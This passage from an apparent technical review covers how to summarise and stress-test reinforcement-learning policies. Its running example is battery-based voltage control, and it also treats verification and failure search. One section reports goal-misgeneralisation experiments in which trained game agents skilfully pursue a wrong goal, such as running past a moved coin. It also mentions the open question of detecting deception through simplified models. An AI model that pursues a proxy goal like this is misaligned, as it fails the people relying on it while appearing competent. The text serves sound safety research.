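The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that future days come from the same setting as the recorded days. Once the electricity company connects car chargers or rewires the line, that assumption fails, and readers need another reason to believe the policy will keep behaving as the medoids show.

### Two policies with one summary

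If two policies choose the same action at every step of every recorded day, their records are identical. A summary computed from those records can't be used to distinguish the policies, however differently they would act in other conditions.

In an invented village, the voltage $v$ at the end of the line never falls below its nominal value of 1.00 during the recording, because the solar plants keep pushing it up. A positive command $u$ charges the batteries and a negative one discharges them. Two policies follow these rules:

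$$u_A = 10\,(v - 1), \qquad u_B = 10\,\lvert v - 1 \rvert$$

| Voltage | In the record? | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | yes | charge at 40% | charge at 40% |
| 1.02 | yes | charge at 20% | charge at 20% |
| 1.00 | yes | do nothing | do nothing |
| 0.96 | no | discharge at 40% | charge at 40% |

Then several households buy electric cars, and on a winter evening the voltage drops to 0.96. Policy A discharges the batteries to support the voltage, while Policy B charges them along with the cars and lowers it further. Training did not favor A over B because both policies earn the same reward on every day without the cars.

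Rewiring the street can expose a similar difference. If house 26, at the far end, always had the highest voltage, a policy that responds to the highest voltage anywhere would act the same as one that responds only to the voltage at house 26. When the company feeds the street from the other end, the highest voltage moves to house 1, and the second policy doesn't respond to it.

Showing the reader all 730 days of a two-year record wouldn't help, because none of them includes a voltage of 0.96. Clustering on latent vectors wouldn't help either, because SBX would still pick its medoids from the same recorded days. It might pick different days for A and B, since two networks can give the same commands but have different latent vectors.

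Real networks do split in this way. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, studied a simulated taxi that must complete passenger jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy for five jobs and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, each with different random starting weights. A program then checked every possible sequence of passengers. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always finished the five jobs.

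The researchers took five such networks and asked for more jobs. The table gives the probability of finishing them all:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimal policy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

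These policies agreed on every episode that the five-job task can produce, which is far more agreement than a record could establish. The number of completed jobs is one of their inputs, so a sixth job probably requires them to drive with an input value they never had to drive with before. Five networks are too few to show how common such differences are, but they do show that policies that behave identically in one setting can do anything from succeed to always fail in a slightly harder one.

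### Do similar conditions bring similar behaviour?

The natural reply is that policy B is contrived, and that in practice a small change in conditions should cause a small change in behaviour. Control engineers can make this precise. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, assume a limit on how fast the next state $f(x,u)$ can change with the current state $x$ and the action $u$:

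$$\lVert f(x,u) - f(x',u') \rVert \le \ell_x \lVert x - x' \rVert + \ell_u \lVert u - u' \rVert$$

The policy has a limit of its own, $\lVert \pi(x) - \pi(x') \rVert \le \ell_\pi \lVert x - x' \rVert$. The constants $\ell$, called Lipschitz constants, are the steepest slopes allowed. If a new day starts at a distance $d_0$ from a recorded one and has the same weather, combining the two limits bounds the distance after $t$ steps:

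$$d_t \le \rho^t d_0, \qquad \rho = \ell_x + \ell_u \ell_\pi$$

Everything depends on whether $\rho$ is above or below 1:

| Steps | Time | Largest deviation if $\rho = 1.05$ | Largest deviation if $\rho = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 hour | 1.2 times the start | 0.81 times |
| 12 | 3 hours | 1.8 times | 0.54 times |
| 48 | 12 hours | 10 times | 0.09 times |
| 96 | 1 day | 108 times | 0.007 times |

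If the voltage difference grows by 5% a step, an initial difference of 0.001 could reach 0.108 by the end of the day, which is wider than the whole permitted band from 0.95 to 1.05. The real difference may be much smaller, but the bound is too loose to rule out any voltage within the band.

A changed network is worse, because it adds a new disturbance at every step. If the change alters the next state by at most $e$, the bound becomes

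$$d_t \le \rho^t d_0 + e\,\frac{\rho^t - 1}{\rho - 1}$$

After 96 steps, the second term is about 2,144 times $e$ for $\rho = 1.05$, but only 20 times $e$ for $\rho = 0.95$. If a new charger shifts the voltage by 0.001 at each step, the maximum deviation for $\rho = 0.95$ is 0.02, which is small enough to be useful to an engineer.

Adding up the constants can make a stable controller look unstable. Suppose a deviation $x$ persists unless the policy acts, and the policy removes a tenth of it at each step, so $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ and $u_t = -0.1\,x_t$. The constants add up to $\rho = 1.1$, which suggests exponential growth, but the deviation shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step. It is better to bound the policy and the network together. Al Makdah and colleagues assume that some policy can bring the system back towards a target state at a fixed rate. Under such a policy, runs that start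 differently end up close to the target and therefore close to one another.

So the similarity argument is useful for a few steps ahead, or for longer when the policy reliably corrects deviations. A slightly larger load in one house is a good candidate for this argument, provided the policy succeeded on the nearby recorded days with some margin.

The constants also have to hold in the new conditions, and the record can't guarantee that. If the batteries never filled during the recording, for example, an analyst would greatly underestimate the slope for the voltage. Even a correct constant may not determine which command a policy will give. Policies A and B both have $\ell_\pi = 10$. Given the recorded command of zero at a voltage of 1.00, the bound allows any command between −0.4 and 0.4 at 0.96, and A and B give commands at opposite ends of that range.

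A designer can limit $\ell_\pi$ during training, as Al Makdah and colleagues do, but in their simulations the policies that were more robust to disturbed measurements performed worse under normal conditions.

### When a reader or a program copies the policy

Small errors can also accumulate when someone reconstructs a policy from examples. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this can happen even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. In the worst case, a smooth, deterministic copy of a smooth policy makes larger errors in operation than on the recorded data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

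Their proof resembles the argument about A and B. The learner faces two possible combinations of system and policy and can't tell from the data which is real. Each policy stabilises its own system but not the other, so a copy that imitates the data well must destabilise one of the systems. In a simulation built to be hard in this way, applying no control eventually did better than any of the learned copies, because the errors without control didn't build up. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives a similar result and points out that the copy can destabilise the system even when the original is stable.

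Simchowitz and colleagues prove the theorem's worst case only for a class of simple copies. They also show that more complex policies can avoid this worst case, and that ordinary imitation works well if the recorded trajectories are sufficiently spread out. The medoid-based policy in SBX looks back over 96 steps, so it falls outside the class of simple copies. Still, a low action error on held-back recordings doesn't guarantee good voltages over a full day, especially on a changed network.

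### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The best-known experiments on agents that act competently but go wrong in new conditions come from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities but behaves as if it had a different goal.

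A medoid from the training episodes would show the agent dodging enemies and collecting the coin. Lage and colleagues modelled two summary readers, and the one who infers a goal from the examples would naturally conclude that the agent's goal is to reach the coin. But "go right" fits every training episode as well as "go to the coin" does.

The other games had the same structure. An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A third was rewarded for opening chests with keys. It had trained where keys were scarce, and it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest when they were plentiful.

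The network's internal value estimates could mislead too. The CoinRun agent had a second component, the critic, that estimated how valuable each situation was, and it gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases where it got there. Someone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

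Success rates in the new setting can also make a policy look more capable than it is. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. Similarly, a voltage policy could succeed on most evenings with car chargers because most of those evenings are easy.

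Modest variety in training often helped. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the training coins were placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent handled coins in any position.

Later work shows that a few examples are not always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of training levels in which the intended and the wrong goal call for different actions. With ordinary training, agents in two of three maze games kept pursuing the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough.

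If each level is worth at most one point and the levels that reveal a wrong rule make up a share $\alpha$ of them, an agent that fails all of those and is perfect elsewhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average. When $\alpha$ is 1%, the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible score, and training may well stop before it learns the right rule. A pattern that makes up 1% of the record is also unlikely to get a medoid, so a scenario summary will probably omit the evidence that the policy learned the wrong rule.

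Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to fix the training by having a program look for levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. In theory, minimising the worst regret prevents the problem throughout the range of levels considered. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version they tested worked when 1% of the training levels were revealing. The strongest version worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000, but it was given the best possible score for each level. In the keys game, a version that had to estimate those scores did worse than ordinary training. When the training levels included no revealing cases, the method could work only if the program could create some, which for a voltage controller would first require someone to add car chargers to the simulator.

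### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

A summary is a simplified model of a policy, and other kinds of simplified model have been easier to test under changed conditions. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the internal numbers that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to. One method ran k-means and replaced each set of numbers with the nearest cluster centre. Another kept only the few directions in which the numbers varied most.

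On sentences with familiar bracket patterns, both simplified versions matched the original model well. The second method needed only four directions to match nearly 100% of the original's predictions. On new patterns, the original still worked almost perfectly, but the simplified versions differed from it considerably. They seem to have kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth, and lost finer ones that the model needed for unfamiliar sentences.

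The researchers found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code. The gap was worst when they simplified a component that helps the model repeat earlier words. The simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java and as few as 61% in other languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no clear gap, so unfamiliar data don't always make a simplification fail.

K-means with cluster centres is the closest of these methods to a medoid summary, since a reader of the summary also replaces each new day with the nearest example. The comparison probably makes the summary look better than it is, because Friedman and colleagues simplified one component and left the rest of the network running, whereas a reader has only three examples to guess from. However, their models were small and their tasks had little to do with control.

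A simplified model can also do better than the original. In the bracket task, a version that attended only to the single most relevant bracket slightly outperformed the full model at greater depths. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a similar reversal for a network that predicts house prices. The training data came from the middle 80% of the income range, and a linear model learned to mimic the network. In that range the network's typical error was 0.199 lower than the linear model's, but for the richest tenth it was 0.086 higher. A simplified model fails as an explanation whether it does better or worse than the original, because either way it misrepresents how the original behaves. For example, a reader who concluded from the medoids that a policy would handle car chargers sensibly would be wrong if the policy did something foolish.

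Work from 2026 explains part of the problem geometrically. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, study explanations that describe a network's internal numbers with a fixed "dictionary" of directions learned from familiar data. Unfamiliar inputs can make the network use other directions. If $\Delta$ measures the mismatch between the directions in the dictionary and those now in use, the part of the loss that a better dictionary could avoid is at least

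$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

where $\gamma$ is positive if the network's main directions stand out clearly from the rest. Any mismatch therefore has a cost. Their repair rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and, by their account, matches or beats full retraining. It needs no correct answers, but it does need the network's internal numbers on the new inputs. An SBX analyst would likewise have to run the policy on the changed feeder, or a simulation of it, before updating the clusters.

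The general question remains open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, calls it the proxy fidelity problem and asks whether finding no sign of deception in a simplified model would justify calling the original safe. Matching outputs alone can't justify that conclusion, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different internal methods.

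### What can be known about unvisited states

An analyst who has the policy itself, and not only its record, can do better. Many policy networks are built from units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Policy B could be such a network with two units:

$$u_B = 10\max(0,\, v-1) + 10\max(0,\, 1-v)$$

Policy A has a minus sign in front of the second term. Both policies follow the same formula for voltages above 1, where only the first unit is active, but their formulas differ below 1, where only the second unit is active. A reader can find this difference by reading the weights, without any recorded days below 1.00.

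Logemann and Veith automate this for larger networks in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*. Each combination of active and inactive units defines a region of possible observations, bounded by flat surfaces, in which the action before any final scaling follows a fixed linear formula. Their program goes through the network layer by layer, discards combinations that no observation can produce, and arranges the rest as a decision tree. This tree reproduces the network exactly, whereas a tree learned from recorded actions covers only what the agent has already done.

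Logemann and Veith applied the method to a very simple controller that observes voltages in a medium-voltage network and adjusts one solar inverter. The tree had only two regions, and almost all the simulated data fell into one of them. A medoid summary would almost certainly have drawn on that region alone. The exact analysis provides a formula for both regions, although they publish the weights only for the one with most of the data. The almost empty region would be a good place to look for unexpected behavior.

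The first difficulty is scale. A network with $n$ such units has up to $2^n$ combinations, and the tree can become very large even after the impossible ones are removed. People also struggle to picture a region with dozens of dimensions, so the method approximates each region with the largest box that fits inside it. In a two-dimensional illustration, the box covers 59.4% of the region. The overview omits the rest, so even an exact analysis may produce an incomplete summary.

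The regions also describe actions but not their consequences. Whether charging at 40% breaks a voltage limit depends on the cables, the batteries and the neighbours. Logemann and Veith acknowledge that guarantees over longer periods are difficult to give, which matters for voltage control because violations must never occur.

Formal verification works out the consequences of a policy's actions by combining the policy with a mathematical model of its surroundings. Gross and colleagues used one form of it, probabilistic model checking, to compare their taxi policies. The program starts from the initial state, gets the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until no new states appear. It can then calculate the exact probability of success, including sequences too rare to appear in any record.

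The number of states soon becomes a problem. The small taxi world had 72,064 states and 335,544 transitions. Considering only actions that at least one of the five policies would choose reduced this to 6,209 states. A low-voltage network is much harder to handle, because rounding the voltages at 26 connection points to ten levels each gives $10^{26}$ combinations. Most of them can't occur, but the program still needs a way to exclude them.

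Verification also covers only the environment described in the model. The model checker correctly gave all five taxi policies a 100% chance of completing five jobs, but four of them had no chance of completing eight. For the village, the company would have to add the chargers to the model, with the numbers and locations it might allow, and rerun the check.

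## How can failures missing from the record be found?

With a simulator, an engineer can test a policy in unusual weather without waiting for it to occur. To see how the voltage-control policy handles a surplus of 14 when the batteries start the day two-thirds full, the engineer sets those two numbers and runs the policy. It is hard to know which days to test, because six features with ten levels each give a million combinations. An analyst who samples them at their natural rates is still limited by the rule of three. Most methods therefore use something already known about the policy or its task to choose the next test.

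### Steering a simulator towards failure

The simplest search varies the starting conditions:

1. The analyst lists what may change, such as the surplus and the batteries' morning charge, and sets limits for each.
2. A program picks a few days at random, runs the policy on them and scores how close each day came to failing.
3. It makes small changes to the days that came closest, runs the changed days and keeps any that come closer still.
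4. It repeats the third step until the policy fails or the budget runs out.

A genetic algorithm does the same with a population of days, and also combines parts of one day with parts of another. The analyst can also vary disturbances during the day, such as passing clouds or false meter readings.

Suppose again that the batteries hold 12 units and that the voltage breaks its limit when more than 3 units of surplus are left over. A day with a surplus of 10 and a morning charge of 2 exactly fills the batteries. Raising either number by one leaves one unit over and raises the voltage slightly, so the program can detect that the change brings the day closer to a failure. Four such steps produce one. If the search starts from a surplus of 6, the batteries absorb all of the surplus even after small changes, so the program can't tell which changes lead toward a failure. Scoring each day by the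 space left in the batteries would solve this, but the analyst would first have to suspect that the batteries play a role in the failures.

Flat scores of this kind are a practical problem. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested four agents that failed only 56 to 226 times in 100,000 random tests. In Cart Pole, every successful run earns the same reward, so a search guided by reward has nothing to follow. Their own method, Prior Random Testing, ignores the results of earlier tests. It begins with the conditions that look hardest from the task itself, such as a fast-moving cart near the edge of its range, and spreads later tests evenly over the rest. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure:

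| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | at least 96,192 | 4,008 |

The last four rows show established guided methods, which needed more tests than random testing in 12 of their 16 results, though sometimes only slightly more. An engineer's guess about the hardest conditions usually helped more. For the village, that would mean starting with the sunniest possible day and full batteries.

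### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

A policy that now fails very rarely probably failed often while it was learning. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used those early failures to train a model to estimate the chance of failure from the starting conditions. They then drew many possible starting conditions, ran the policy only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the policy failed.

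They tested five agents that drove a simulated car and five that kept a simulated humanoid standing. For the median driving agent, random testing took 1,000 episodes to find a crash and the guided search took 5. For the median humanoid, random testing took 110,000 episodes (77 hours) to find a failure and the guided search took 33 (6 minutes), plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The humanoid had trained for about 300,000 episodes, and the same number of random tests would still have had a 6.5% chance of finding no failure.

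The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Rerunning the starting conditions that caused failures in training takes less computation and often works, but one humanoid agent no longer failed on any of them, though it still failed on others.

The best recent results extend this idea. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, train a world model, a network that predicts how an episode will unfold, on the log of the agent's training. Given a new starting configuration, it imagines several episodes and estimates how likely they are to end in failure. Ranking 3,000 configurations takes about 30 seconds, and only the 50 most promising go to the real simulator. The table gives the average number of new failures in those 50 runs, using the best search method for each task:

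| Task | Random testing | Best competing method | DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 0.5 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | at most 4 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| Driving from camera images | under 1 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

DreamTest's lead over the best competitor is statistically significant on two tasks but could be chance on the third, the humanoid. Its results come from ten world models per agent, each taking between 20 minutes and an hour to train. That training time is reasonable if simulator runs are slow, and well worth it if each test needs a physical vehicle.

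Xu and colleagues also show that failure counts can easily mislead. More than half of the parking failures in the training log did not recur when they reran the same configurations with the finished agent. In the driving task, one genetic search produced 36.8 failures per 50 runs, but 33 of them were exact copies of failures in the log. An analyst who wants to add failures to a summary should therefore rerun each one with the current policy and remove duplicates.

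The world model was worse at telling failures from successes in some unseen conditions, depending on what had changed. For familiar kinds of parking layout, it ranked a random failure above a random success 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This fell to 63% when the car had to reach parking slots that were absent from the log, but was 81% for starting positions outside the familiar range.

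### The most likely path to a failure

A search that can change the weather every 15 minutes may break the policy with a sequence of clouds that no village will ever see. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence that causes a failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes the method and applies it to a system that prevents aircraft collisions. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the problem as

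$$\max_{a_0,\ldots,a_t} P(s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E$$

Here $a_0, \ldots, a_t$ are the disturbances, $s_0, \ldots, s_t$ are the resulting states and $E$ is the set of failures. A second learner chooses the disturbances. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop in which the learner picks a disturbance, the simulator applies it, the system under test responds, and the simulator returns the disturbance's likelihood and whether a failure has occurred. The learner uses this information to improve its next attempt and does not need access to the system's internals.

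Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, reward the learner as follows:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the episode ends in a collision} \\ -\alpha - c\,d_{\min} & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(a) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

An unlikely disturbance has a low $\log p(a)$, so the learner uses one only where it helps cause a collision. The constant $\alpha$ penalises an episode without a collision, and $d_{\min}$, the closest approach to another vehicle, makes the penalty smaller for a near miss. For voltage control, $d_{\min}$ could be the smallest gap between the voltage and its limit. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that without a term like $d_{\min}$, the learner may stick to likely disturbances and never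 find a failure. They found failures without such a term by using Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for hard exploration problems.

Warner and colleagues tested a commercial truck's planning software, which relies on rules and optimisation and is not a learned policy. In their scenario a car cuts in front of the truck, and the learner adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generator on the most dangerous 30% of error sequences. The costs below follow from their run times at $1.20 an hour:

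| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Collisions in test runs | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | none | 2,000 | 0 | $31 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | $17 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 9 | $20 |

The $17 excludes a preliminary search for good settings, in which the researchers trained 15 configurations for 300 episodes each. The collisions that adaptive stress testing found, about 284 in all, were variations on a few patterns. The diffusion method found nine, which were more varied and needed only errors about as likely as ordinary ones. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. A search for voltage failures also needs to check whether each failure was avoidable, because on some days no possible command would keep the voltage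 within its limits.

### How often would a found failure happen?

The 94.6% is not a crash rate, since the learner was trying to cause crashes. Importance sampling can recover a natural failure rate from tests that deliberately include too many dangerous conditions. If condition $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in nature and $q(x)$ in the tests, each test gets the weight $w = p/q$, and the estimated failure rate is

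$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i c_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that 1% of the village's days combine strong sun with half-full batteries. An engineer simulates 1,000 days and makes half of them dangerous:

| Kind of day | Natural share | Share of tests | Weight | Tests | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
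| Dangerous | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 500 | 50 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The policy failed in 5% of the tests, but the weighted estimate is 1 failure in 1,000 days. If the policy really fails on a tenth of dangerous days and never on ordinary ones, the standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Testing at the natural rate would take about 53,000 days to be as precise.

The weak point is the assumption that the policy never fails on ordinary days. After 500 ordinary days without a failure, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.6% on such days, six times the estimate for all days. A single failure among them would have tripled the estimate. If the engineer had tested no ordinary days, the estimate would have left out any failures on them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which concerns language models, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical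 Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) both guard against extreme weights by drawing some tests from the natural distribution. If a tenth of the tests come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the most precise estimate comes from testing each condition in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the condition occurs and $f(x)$ is the chance of failure under it. If the policy failed on one ordinary day in 10,000, 24% of the tests should go to dangerous days, because ordinary days are much more common. Nobody knows $f$ in advance, so they used their predictor in its place. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, they needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000.

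*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses the cross-entropy method to learn where to test. The method runs a batch of tests, shifts the sampling towards the conditions that produced failures, and repeats. Uesato and colleagues had rejected this approach for their humanoid because it needs some failures to start with, and finding enough of them would have taken more episodes than training did.

### Evolving starting states to show unusual behaviour

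REACT (Revealing Evolutionary Action Consequence Trajectories) searches for a varied set of demonstrations, which may or may not include failures. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, start with ten starting states, run the policy from each, and use a genetic algorithm to replace the least informative ones over 40 generations. A run $\tau$ gets the score

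$$F(\tau) = D_g(\tau) + \min_{t} \left\lVert \begin{pmatrix} D_l(\tau) \\ C(\tau) \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} D_l(t) \\ C(t) \end{pmatrix} \right\rVert_2$$

where $t$ ranges over the other demonstrations. Global diversity $D_g$ is the distance to the most similar other demonstration, as a share of the largest possible distance. Local diversity $D_l$ is the share of all positions that the run visits. Certainty $C$ is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took. A hesitant run therefore scores well only if the other demonstrations are more confident.

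Altmann and colleagues judged each set of demonstrations by its fidelity, which they define as the average gap between a run's reward and the mean reward, with longer runs counting more. Fidelity measures how varied the outcomes are, but doesn't test whether a reader can predict them.

| Policy | Random starts | REACT | Search for high fidelity directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
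| Grid with holes | 1.5 | over 2 | under 0.3 |
| Robot arm, early in training | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Robot arm, halfway | 1.5 | about 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Robot arm, fully trained | 0.17 | about 0.17 | 0.25 |

REACT did best with immature policies. On the empty grid, it found starting states where the agent stood still, which random sampling sometimes missed. The researchers had stopped that agent's training early and used only one starting state, so unusual behaviour was easy to find. The fully trained arm succeeded from practically everywhere, so although REACT's demonstrations covered more of its workspace, there was no failure to reveal. These experiments don't include the important case for a scenario summary, a mature policy with a few rare failures.

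### Generating problem days for a village network

*Targeted Scenario Generation in Low-Voltage Distribution Grids Using a Genetic Algorithm* (Kvesić, Štumberger and two colleagues, 2026) presents a way to search for scenarios that cause a chosen violation in a power network. The user specifies the violation's type, location, timing and duration. The genetic algorithm then searches for a combination of solar plants, batteries and car chargers, with randomly selected consumption and generation curves, that produces it. The paper demonstrates the method on a standard low-voltage test network with an excessive voltage, an overloaded line and a combination of violations.

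This would help with unseen conditions as well as rare ones, because the program can add equipment that the recorded network didn't have. But the violations are in the network, and the published summary doesn't mention a learned controller, so an engineer would still have to run the policy on each scenario to see whether it prevents the violation, makes it worse or causes another elsewhere. The scenarios also come without frequencies, so they don't show how likely such a day is.

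Engineers can also use dangerous states to improve a policy. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, collect states in which a controller acted unsafely during training and restart some later training episodes from them. On a small simulated grid, this raised rewards and reduced line overloads. Because retraining changes the policy, engineers then need a new record and a new summary.

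### When a search finds nothing

A search, like formal verification, covers only what its model of the village contains, so it can't reveal failures caused by car chargers or ageing batteries if the model leaves them out. The simulator can also produce failures that wouldn't happen in reality, and Warner and colleagues did not test whether their collisions would occur on a road. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, reduce this problem by combining many easily run tests on a stand-in system with a few on the real target, and using the differences to correct the predictions. Their method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

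Even with a perfect simulator, the value of a clean result depends on the search's power, which is its chance of finding a flaw that exists. Suppose an engineer is 50% sure that the policy has no serious flaw. By Bayes' rule, a clean search should raise this to 91% if its power is 90%, but only to 56% if its power is 20%. The engineer can roughly estimate the power by running the same search on versions of the policy with known flaws, preferably rare ones.

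The number of tests is a poor substitute for this check. On Mountain Car, G-Model needed at least 96,192 tests on average to find a failure that random testing found after 2,177. Someone who stopped G-Model after 10,000 tests would very probably have found no failures, even though the policy was faulty.

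## Do other ways of choosing examples include the rare cases?

A search can add failures to a record, but readers learn of them only if the summary includes them. K-means and k-medoids tend to leave out small groups, because splitting a large group usually reduces total distance more. Other selection rules have different objectives, and some pick a failure almost at once.

We can test other ways of choosing examples on the invented record of 1,000 days, which has 600 mild days around 0, 395 sunny days around 10 and five failures at 14. For the figures below, we assume that the mild and sunny days closely follow the normal curve, so the sunniest successful day is at about 13.

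### Taking the most distant day

Farthest-first selection starts with any day and keeps adding the day that is farthest from all the examples chosen so far. It is a quick, approximate way to minimise

$$\max_{x}\, \min_{m \in M} d(x, m)$$

where $M$ is the set of examples. K-medoids adds up the distances of all days, while this formula contains only the largest one, so it doesn't matter how many ordinary days there are.

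If the program starts near 0, it picks a failure day second, at a distance of 14. The third example is the least sunny of the sunny days, at about 7, and the fourth and last is a typical sunny day, at about 10.5.

If we add a day on which a faulty meter reported a surplus of 40, the program picks that day second and the failure third. A few more faulty readings, each far from the others, would push the failure out of a short summary, because the rule picks unusual days whether or not they are dangerous.

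Choosing the most distant example also depends on failures being farther away than ordinary days, and when whole trajectories are compared, they may not be. In 100 dimensions with equal spread, a failure displaced by 4 standard deviations lies about 14.7 standard deviations from an ordinary day. The most distant of a thousand ordinary days would be about 17 away, so the program would pick that day instead of the failure.

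### Prototypes and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that typical examples are rarely enough to convey a complex data set, and that people also need to see what those examples miss. Their method, MMD-critic, first chooses typical examples, called prototypes, and then chooses examples from places where the prototypes match the data poorly, called criticisms.

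Both steps use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel is

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-y)^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the width $w$. For $n$ recorded days and a set $S$ of prototypes, the first step maximises

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j)$$

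The first term is large when the prototypes resemble many days, and the second lowers the score when they resemble one another. At each step, the program adds the prototype that raises $J$ most. With a width of 1, it picks a mild day near 0 and then a sunny day near 10, which are the same two examples that k-means picks. A third prototype would be another mild day.

The second step uses the witness function, which compares the density of the data at a point with the density of the prototypes:

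$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} k(x, x_j)$$

A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent days like $x$, and a negative value means that they over-represent them. (*Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* had already used the witness function to locate the places where a statistical model fits worst.) The program then looks for the set $C$ of criticisms that maximises

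$$\sum_{l \in C} \lvert f(x_l) \rvert + \log\det K_{C,C}$$

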